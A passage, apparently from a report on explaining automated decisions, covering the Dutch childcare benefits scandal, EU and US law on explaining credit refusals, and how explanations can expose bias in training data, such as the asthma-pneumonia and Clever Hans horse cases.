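The first two come from developers, who may not know how a customer will use the model. A company that sells the lender a scoring model can report the model's error rates, but it can't know how often the lender's officers overrule it. The lender has to add that itself, most naturally in an impact assessment. Canada's federal government makes departments answer a questionnaire about each planned system, and the answers determine which of four impact levels the system gets. At the two highest levels, a person must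 make the final decision.

People often leave these documents incomplete. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on limitations and evaluation were among those they neglected most. A companion study of more than 7,000 dataset cards found that 86% of the 100 most downloaded had all the suggested sections, compared with 8% of those nobody had downloaded. The pattern is discouraging because an auditor needs the limitations and test results more than the training details, although most of these models and datasets have nothing to do with loans or benefits.

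Registers have a different problem, which is that organisations do not enter their systems. The British government's template is good. It asks for the previous process, the alternatives considered, how the tool fits into the decision, and how people can appeal. Completing it became mandatory for central government departments in 2024, yet a parliamentary committee complained that the register held only 33 records by January 2025. People cannot use the register to scrutinise a system that is missing from it, so the number of entries matters as much as their quality.

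### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The authority used an algorithm, but most of the harm came from human decisions around it. Many people nonetheless remember the scandal as the work of a discriminatory algorithm.

The Dutch childcare benefit reimburses part of a family's childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance and later reclaims any excess. About 583,000 households receive it, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. In 2013 the tax authority introduced a "risk classification model" to find applications likely to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked, largely from the data protection authority's findings. The developers compared correct and incorrect past applications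 and arrived at several dozen risk factors, each worth a number of points. The tax authority automatically approved applications with low totals and sent those with the highest totals to caseworkers.

Although the model officially only chose which files a person would read, the authority suspended a parent's payments as soon as the model selected her. The caseworker who opened her file received no information about why her score was high, and so had little basis for dismissing the reasons behind it.

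One risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and non-Dutch applicants received higher risk scores as a result. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to accept given those scores. The authority stopped using the factor in October 2018 and removed it from the model in April 2019, according to a state secretary's letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications.

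A faithful explanation of a foreign parent's score would have exposed this factor, provided that it compared her with a Dutch citizen and not with another foreigner. It would have omitted nearly everything else:

| Human choice | In an explanation of one score? |
|---|---|
| Counting the lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk | Yes, with a suitable comparison |
| Suspending payments on selection | No |
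| Withholding the reasons for a score from caseworkers | No |
| Searching for applicants by nationality after a fraud alert | No |
| Reclaiming all benefits over a missing signature | No |
| Denying payment plans on the basis of the amount owed | No |
| Expecting fraud detection to pay for itself | No |

Officials carried out the searches by nationality outside the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Removing citizenship from the model would not have prevented these searches.

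The recovery rules did great damage, particularly to poorer families. The state reimbursed up to 96% of childcare costs for low-income households and 33.3% for high-income ones. Suppose two families, one at each rate, both spent €9,000 on childcare in a year, and a caseworker labelled both as fraudsters over a missing signature and reclaimed the whole year's benefit. The poorer family would owe €8,640 and the richer one €2,997. The authority presumed deliberate intent or gross negligence in anyone with this label who owed more than €3,000, and refused to let them pay in instalments. The poorer family would therefore have had to repay everything at once, while the richer one could still have asked for a payment plan, regardless of either family's nationality or risk score.

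Officials also had a motive to be harsh. The authority had to show that its new methods of detecting fraud recovered enough money to cover their cost, which Amnesty calls a "perverse incentive" to seize money whether or not the accusations were correct. This incentive belongs under rationale, and it may be the most revealing fact in the case. Amnesty's description of the model as a small but important part of the scandal seems about right.

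The evidence on dual nationality is less clear than the press coverage suggested. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that in May 2018 the authority still had more than 1.4 million people on file as dual nationals, years after it should have deleted the information, and that this affected their chances of getting the benefit. The government later told the lower house of parliament that caseworkers could see a second nationality on their screens, but that the regulator had not found that they used it to select people. The regulator still considered processing this information discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*).

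People who could see many cases at once uncovered the pattern. According to DutchNews.nl (2019), a daycare centre in Almere noticed that half its parents had lost the benefit and that almost all of them had foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven found that an official was keeping records about parents with dual nationality. The parents themselves knew little about why they had lost the benefit, because the tax authority consistently refused to tell them which information it thought was wrong or what evidence was missing.

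The cabinet resigned in January 2021 and promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each. Redress has been both too broad and too narrow. According to a newspaper investigation relayed by NL Times in *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), at least 20,000 recipients were not really victims, so the number of people compensated is a poor measure of the harm. A court in The Hague has also held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, in a ruling published on 25 November 2026. Three members of parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), raised the ruling with the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

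The tax authority did not assess the model's effects on human rights before using it. A compulsory assessment would have required someone to write down why a foreign passport should count as a risk, and an outsider could have objected in 2013 instead of 2019. But a process explanation alone might not have prevented the scandal. Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble, and those in charge took years to acknowledge the problem.

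Amnesty called for compulsory assessments and a public register. The Netherlands opened a register in December 2022. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government. Only 5% were in the register, and organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. The tax authority's records seem to have remained weak. *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (Bits of Freedom, October 2025) reported that the regulator had found half of the tax authority's algorithms to be unsubstantiated, a conclusion the tax authority considered exaggerated.

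### A sample explanation for the loan

For the refused loan applicant, a process explanation need not be long. With invented details, the lender's might read:

> The credit risk team trained the model on the lender's loans from 2019 to 2023 to predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind within a year. The team left out postcode because accuracy barely changed without it. The head of credit set the cut-off at a score of 40, where about one borrower in ten defaults. The lender does not know how many of the people it refuses would have repaid. It adopted the model in 2024 to handle small loans more cheaply and reduce defaults. A points scorecard was nearly as accurate, but the lender expects the model to prevent about 20 more defaults in every 10,000 loans. The lender does not use the scores to set interest rates or collect debts. A loan officer sees the score, reads the file and can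 overrule the model. Last year officers approved 2% of applicants who scored below 40. In a trial, seeing the score changed at least 17 of every 100 decisions. An officer spent four minutes on this application and confirmed the refusal.

A lender's lawyers would probably want to delete the admission about the scorecard and the four minutes, but the applicant can use those details to challenge the refusal. She can ask whether 20 defaults justify a model she cannot check. She can also see from the 2% figure that officers rarely change a refusal on the file alone, so she knows to bring new evidence, such as proof that the missed payment was the bank's mistake.

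## What the law requires an explanation to contain

The lender in the sample explanation provided that information voluntarily. The amount of information the refused applicant could have demanded depends on where she lives and, under parts of European law, on how much a person contributed to the decision.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, deals with automated decisions in three places:

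- Article 22 bars organisations from making decisions solely by automated means if these have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person bring in a human, state her view and contest the decision.
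- Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about its significance and expected consequences.
- Recital 71, in the law's introduction, lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty on its own.

The word "explanation" therefore appears only in the recital, which is not binding. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of a particular decision. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general, which is possible before it has decided anything, and explaining why it decided one case as it did. Articles 13 and 14, which set out what an organisation must tell people when it obtains their data, use the same phrase as Article 15,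 "the logic involved". There is usually no decision to explain at that point, so the phrase can only refer to the system in general, and they argued that it should mean the same in Article 15. Legislators had also considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text but left it in the recital.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also pointed out that the argument about timing does not apply to Article 15, since people can still make a request under it after a decision has been made.

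On the narrow reading, the lender would only have to tell the refused applicant that its model considers income and payment history, and she could hardly use that to contest a score of 20.

Another gap involved companies that calculate scores but do not make the final decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, had supplied a score to a bank, which then refused a loan. The agency gave the applicant the score and a broad outline of its method but kept the weights secret, arguing that the bank had made the decision. If that were right, the applicant could not have got a full explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have had to reveal it. In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

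### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The court settled most of the dispute in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused the contract to a woman known in the proceedings as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, claiming a trade secret protected it from having to say more.

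The agency lost in October 2019, when the Austrian court found that it had not given CK enough information to understand her score. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The judgment was final, and the City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing it. The agency disclosed nothing more, but the city decided that the agency had already done its duty. CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her.

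According to the expert, the agency had to give CK at least her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that she could check this information, the agency also had to provide a list of the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK had good reason to check, because the information she had received indicated that her credit standing was very good, yet the actual assessment had led to her refusal.

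In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The court reached this conclusion partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in some languages, importance in others and intelligibility in English and German, and the court decided that the information should have all three qualities. It also reasoned from the purpose of the right, much as Selbst and Powles had, because people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

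"Actually applied" is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. A credit agency cannot meet it with a plausible account of how credit scoring generally works. If "equal weighting" does not account for the assessment that led to CK's refusal, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it obtained the actual result. A lender that cites income when its model relied mostly on postcode has not explained the procedure it applied. Whether a local approximation such as LIME's would meet the requirement is less clear. LIME's formula reaches the same decision as the lender's model for the refused applicant, but it isn't the procedure the lender used, and the judgment does not specify how much error is acceptable.

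### Why a formula is not enough

The Vienna court's expert had wanted the agency to disclose its formula. According to the Court of Justice, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the law, because neither is concise and intelligible. A lender that sent an applicant all 500 of its decision trees would therefore break the law, even though the information was accurate.

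An organisation cannot refuse to explain a decision because its model is too complicated. It must describe the procedure so that the person can understand which of her data it used. This gives lenders a reason to use simpler models, but the judgment does not require them to, and they may prefer to buy an explanation tool instead.

The judges suggested that, for assessments like CK's, the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The lender could tell the refused applicant that either an ordinary income or a clean payment record would have got her the loan, which is much easier to act on than a formula. This is only an example of what a national court might accept, so a lender would be unwise to treat it as a guarantee.

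Such an explanation may leave out her postcode, but the lender must still make clear which personal data it used, so she would at least learn that the model had received it. She would not learn how much the postcode affected the decision, and she would need to know roughly what proxies are to see why it might matter.

A different part of Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data, which lets them check it for errors. If the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake, the applicant can find the error in this copy and demand a correction. For many refused borrowers, that may be more useful than any explanation of the model.

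### Trade secrets

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights in a credit model could easily qualify. Austrian law normally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a company's trade secrets, regardless of what those people stood to lose.

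The Court of Justice held that a member state cannot decide in advance whether the applicant's interest in an explanation outweighs the interest in protecting trade secrets or other people's data. A data protection authority or a court, not the company, must weigh these interests in each case. If the company believes an explanation would reveal protected information, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The GDPR's recitals add that protecting secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

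This improves considerably on Loomis's case, in which the judges never learned how COMPAS weighted his answers. Here a judge or regulator sees the protected material even if the applicant does not, and can also test whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be detailed enough for CK to verify it herself. The judgment gives her no general right to other people's scores for this purpose, but an authority or a court can obtain and compare them. This comes close to the independent access that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommended.

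The right to an explanation is hard to enforce. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after CK won a final judgment in Austria, and it then sent the case back to Vienna. Few people would go to that trouble over a €10 phone contract, and a company that expects them to give up has little reason to explain much on the first request.

### When a loan officer takes part

Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by automated means, and the lender's officer in the sample explanation read the file for four minutes. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by the Austrian social affairs ministry, explains how lawyers have treated such cases. A decision is still solely automated if a person merely passes on the computer's result. The reviewer needs the training and authority to depart from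 it. But according to a widespread view, Article 22 no longer applied once a person really examined each case, even if that person tended to defer to the machine.

On that view, the lender's officers could agree with the score 97% of the time and still keep the decision outside Article 22. The SCHUFA judgment shifted the emphasis to how strongly the decision depends on the score. SCHUFA was an outside agency, so a lender that scores its own applicants might argue that the judgment does not apply to it. There seems little reason for an applicant to lose her explanation because the lender built the model itself, but a court would have to decide. The lender's own trial of how much the score influences its officers would be important evidence in that case.

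For ordinary consumer loans, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 makes much of this argument unnecessary. It gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a credit assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, and member states had to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. Borrowers can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also state their view and ask for a review. A lender that rejects an application has to tell the borrower if it used automated processing.

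The directive also limits what the explanation can legitimately contain. As Wendehorst and Dorffner describe its implementation in Austria, lenders must base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use sensitive categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin, or information from social networks. A lender whose explanation mentioned the applicant's social network posts would therefore be admitting that it had used prohibited data. Mortgages fall under separate legislation with fewer explicit limits on data.

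In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the draft, a decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make it easier for lenders to automate refusals. Another part of the proposal would let organisations reject access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. If an applicant wanted an explanation in order to sue for discrimination, the lender might then argue that she was abusing the right.

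None of this is law yet. According to Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament was still considering the proposal in mid-August, and a committee decision was outstanding. On its page *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the consultancy usd AG expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their use. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who is entitled to public benefits. The Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it, so a lender that builds and uses its own model has both sets of duties.

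Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it properly. Providers must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, the features that help explain its output. This information goes to the deployer rather than the loan applicant, but it still affects her because a lender that buys a model cannot explain to her what the provider has not disclosed.

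Article 86, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives her the right to demand from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The first requirement resembles the recommendation in the EU's ethics guidelines that organisations disclose a system's influence. The lender would have to explain how the score affected her application, not just how the model produced it.

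The Parliament added this right late in the negotiations. Neither the Commission's draft nor the position of the member states' governments contained it. Wendehorst and Dorffner describe it as the Act's only individual right in the strict sense. It applies if the deployer made the decision "on the basis of" the system's output, which they take to include any use that could substantially influence the result. That covers more decisions than Article 22 does, though the difference has been smaller since SCHUFA. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

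The Act does not treat a system as high-risk if it only performs certain limited tasks, such as preparing an assessment, and does not materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner think the right to an explanation does not apply if the provider's system falls into this category from the start. But a company that uses a high-risk system cannot avoid giving an explanation by claiming that it used the system only for preparation. Otherwise any employer could refuse a request by describing its ranking tool as a mere aid.

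Article 86 also does not apply where EU law already provides the same right. A borrower whose lender must explain its assessment under the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive would gain little from Article 86, except perhaps a fuller account of the model's role. The article would probably matter more to job applicants. A hiring manager who glances at the candidates a screening tool has marked red before rejecting them may have done enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, but she has almost certainly decided on the basis of the tool's output, which is the kind of decision Article 86 covers.

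### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them a few days before that date. The European Union cited delays in preparing the technical standards that providers would use to comply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Parliament adopted the amendment on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July.

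The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, as the law firm summaries SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* both report. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 13 is in Section 2, so providers have until those dates to comply with it. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not cover. Before the postponement, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave 2 August 2026 as Article 86's starting date, and Article 113 still sets that date for every provision without a date of its own. Going by the timetable alone, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

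One difficulty is that Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which lists credit scoring. That seems reasonable, but a lender's lawyer would contest it.

The rule for existing systems, Article 111(2), is a bigger problem for her. As amended, it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems in service before the new start date only if the design of those systems changes significantly on or after that date. "Operators" includes deployers, and the exemption covers the whole Act except its prohibitions, not just Chapter III. Every credit model in use today went into service before December 2027. If courts take the exemption literally, no private lender has to answer an Article 86 request yet, and the model this lender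 adopted in 2024 could remain exempt for years. Retraining the model on newer loans might not count as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The exemption could arguably be read more narrowly. Its apparent purpose is to spare companies the cost of redesigning systems they already use, and a lender can explain a refusal without redesigning anything. But the wording favours the lender, so for now an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

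The postponement also delays a duty that was supposed to support Article 86. Deployers will have to tell people that a high-risk system played a part in a decision about them, but this duty is in Section 3 and so starts in December 2027. Without such a notice, many people will not know that they have anything to ask about. Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that a company should have to give some account of how it decided if there are objective signs that it used such a system, including the system's common use in the sector.

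The penalties for refusing an explanation are uncertain too. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking listed provisions, including the duty of notice but not Article 86. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that member states must still provide effective penalties for refusing an explanation, though they can choose the form. In their view, Austria could rely on claims for damages only if it also allowed compensation for non-financial harm. The financial loss from a missing explanation is hard to prove because it is mainly a worse chance of winning another case.

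They also suggest that Austria extend its consumer conciliation service to people who have been refused a loan. The service is free or cheap and would otherwise suit these disputes well, but it handles only disputes that arise from a contract. A rejected applicant usually has no contract with the bank, so the people most likely to want an explanation cannot use the service.

### Credit refusals in the United States

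American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and the duty applies whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The regulation expressly states that failing to meet the lender's internal standards or to reach the required score is not a sufficient explanation.

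The official interpretation of the regulation also requires something like faithfulness. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons it gives must be factors scored in that system, and it may not leave out any principal reason. It must disclose even a factor whose connection with creditworthiness is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and according to the interpretation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

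The refused applicant's letter might therefore give two reasons, adapted from the regulation's sample form: delinquent credit obligations, and income insufficient for the amount of credit requested. Both are true, but she could not tell from them that fixing either problem alone would have been enough. A European lender might tell her this. Two lenders with the same model might also send different letters, because the choice of reference applicant can change which reason comes first.

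The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. The 2022 circular stated that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons, even if they don't understand their own models. The 2023 circular warned lenders against simply ticking the closest item on the sample form. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

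In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents as part of a general retreat from this kind of guidance. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and the regulation rather than the circulars. But they may worry less about giving vague reasons if they expect the bureau to pursue fewer cases. Applicants can still sue, and the Act allows punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case.

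The law has changed more in what an applicant can do with a truthful reason. Disparate impact means harm that a seemingly neutral practice does to a protected group out of proportion to others. Regulation B used to recognise it, so a lender could be liable if its use of postcodes led to many more refusals in one ethnic group, even if it did not intend to discriminate. The bureau proposed removing disparate impact from the regulation in November 2025, and the rule took effect in July 2026. Lenders must still explain refusals, but a pattern that those explanations might help to expose no longer violates the regulation. Courts could still read the Act itself differently, because a 2024 Supreme Court decision means they no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law.

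Colorado has made a similar choice. Its 2024 AI law required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and to explain adverse decisions. In May 2026 the state replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law keeps a duty to explain but drops the duty of care. An explanation is much less useful to someone who has no rule to invoke after reading it.

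### What the refused applicant would receive

Suppose that the lender's model gives the applicant 20 points, and that an officer reads her file and confirms the refusal:

| Law | Does it cover her? | What she could get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Only if the officer's part is nominal or, perhaps, if the decision depends strongly on the score | On request, which data the lender used and how they led to the result, for instance that either change would have got her the loan |
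| Consumer Credit Directive | Yes, for an ordinary consumer loan | On request, an explanation of the assessment and its effect on the decision, plus a review by a person |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Doubtful for a model already in service | On request, the role of the model and the main elements of the decision |
| Regulation B | Yes | The main reasons, either with the refusal or on request: missed payment and low income |

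The American letter is the most predictable. Lenders know the format, and the applicant does not have to show how much the officer contributed to the decision. The European explanations could be more useful, since they may tell her what would have changed the result or how much the score mattered. But she has to ask for them, and she may have to argue about which law applies before she gets a proper answer.

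Much of the sample explanation goes beyond what any of the four laws requires. The applicant has no clear right to know why the lender set the cut-off at 40, what it counted as a bad loan, or that a scorecard was nearly as accurate. None of the laws entitles her to the approval and error rates for men and women.

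## How explanations can reveal bias in training data

For a refused applicant who doesn't know the lender's error rates for men and women, an explanation may be the only hint that the model learned something unfair. Many researchers expect explanations to be good for revealing such unfairness. Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, reviewed the literature and concluded that explainability can "ensure fairness". Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, are more doubtful. They sorted the claims in 175 articles into seven types, including the claim that explanations let people analyse the sources of unfairness, and found that many claims were vague about how explanations would help. Whether an explanation reveals bias depends largely on how the bias got into the data.

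### Four routes into the data

The sample may be unrepresentative. The lender knows how loans turned out only for people it approved, so its records may contain very few borrowers with both a low income and a missed payment. Those few were probably exceptions whom a loan officer had some reason to trust. An explanation of the applicant's score would list her low income and missed payment whether or not the sample was representative. To notice the problem, a reader would also need to see how many past borrowers resembled her.

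Training data can also record past discrimination as fact. Suppose an employer trains a screening model on its old hiring decisions, and its managers used to turn down good candidates who had taken time off to raise children. The data lists those candidates as unsuitable. An explanation could reveal this bias only if it showed that the model counts career gaps against applicants, and if the reader had some reason to think the managers had been wrong.

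Sometimes the label measures the wrong thing. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, describe a popular dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, which reports household income for married people. An explanation would show that being married makes a high-income prediction more likely, but this looks plausible, so only a reader who knew how the dataset defined income would suspect an error.

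Finally, a feature may be correlated with the label by accident. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, and a model that relies on one a Clever Hans predictor. Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he was responding to the questioners' facial expressions and failed when he could not see their faces. An explanation can expose a shortcut by highlighting the irrelevant feature, but usually only if the case being explained contains that feature.

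### Asthma and pneumonia

In a well-known case from the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one method produced readable rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The researchers knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the data was real, however, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The label recorded who died after treatment, but the hospitals needed to know who would be in danger without it. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent home some of the patients who most needed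 to be admitted.

Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers were sure the networks had learned the asthma pattern too and knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They still decided against using the networks because they could not tell what else might be wrong. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network trained on their records might rate them as low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma from negative to zero or positive.

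Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the same project and tested it on another 4,352. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and the asthma effect appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, two patterns that the original project had missed. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

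The model's curves also exposed a gap in the data. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Hospital staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero, the value recorded for 91% of patients. Caruana and colleagues propose showing the number of patients at each value alongside every curve, which would make such gaps easy to spot.

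An expert can repair an additive model by deleting a term or redrawing its curve. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for this. Deleting the asthma effect reduced accuracy by only 0.0004 and gave asthma patients an average risk, which is probably still too low. Retraining without the asthma feature might work less well, because other features, such as wheezing, could take over part of its effect.

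Whether the asthma effect is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unedited model suits health insurers, who presumably want to predict patients' outcomes under normal care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

This case supports interpretable models more than it supports post-hoc explanations, because the researchers found the asthma rule in a model whose rules they could already read, rather than extracting it from a neural network.

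### Horses and source tags

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used a post-hoc method to find a fault in an image classifier. They studied a neural network and an older type of classifier that recognised objects in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were very good at recognising horses. For each photograph they computed a heatmap, which divides the model's output among the pixels, much as SHAP divides a score among features. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, but the older classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner, where a small line of text gave the source of the photograph.

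*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the training images were collected automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and that the horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. Nobody had noticed the watermarks, since people rarely look through thousands of training images.

The researchers then altered the pictures to test their suspicion. Cutting out the tag greatly reduced the older classifier's confidence that the picture showed a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from car to horse.

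Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar ones. For horses it found four groups: a horse and rider, a tag in a portrait picture, a tag in a landscape picture, and hurdles or other surroundings of horse riding. The program also revealed that the neural network had come to treat padding at the edges of pictures as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had added the padding because the network accepts only square images, and in aeroplane pictures it was mostly plain blue. They had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 types of object without noticing this problem.

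### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam had a more mixed result with Smart Check, a model it built to select welfare applications for investigation. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model similar to the one Caruana and colleagues used. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses, and left out nationality and gender. The city described the model and its use of historical training data in the Dutch Algorithm Register, and gave journalists several versions of the model.

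In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients. The committee's feedback led the city to use fewer features and to drop some that could introduce bias, such as age. Disclosure changed the model in this case, although the committee was commenting on a plan and not on an explanation of anyone's score. The committee's members wanted the city to abandon the project, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

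The city found the model's most serious fault by comparing error rates between groups. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, among people whose applications did not warrant investigation, the original model flagged 43.9% of those without Dutch nationality and 25.9% of those with it. Reading the model's curves would not have revealed this, because none of them concerned nationality. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) shows how this can happen with an example from German credit data. The explanation of one man's good rating never mentions gender, but it applies only to men.

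It isn't clear how the bias got into the model. The city found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants and men, which suggests that the model didn't copy the prejudices of earlier investigators. The training sample was unrepresentative, since more than half of its cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

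The developers could read the model but still did not know what caused the bias, so they tried to correct it by reweighting the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had warranted investigation and more to their Western counterparts. In tests, this removed most of the difference between the groups. But when the city used the model on real applications in the summer of 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often than others. The city dropped the project that November.

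### Tracing a decision to training records

A feature attribution describes how the model treats a case, while the source of a bias lies in the training records. Another kind of explanation identifies those records by estimating how the result would have changed if a particular record had been missing from the data. One could simply remove the record and retrain the model, but this takes too long with thousands of records. An influence function gives an estimate without retraining:

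change in *F* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*F*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

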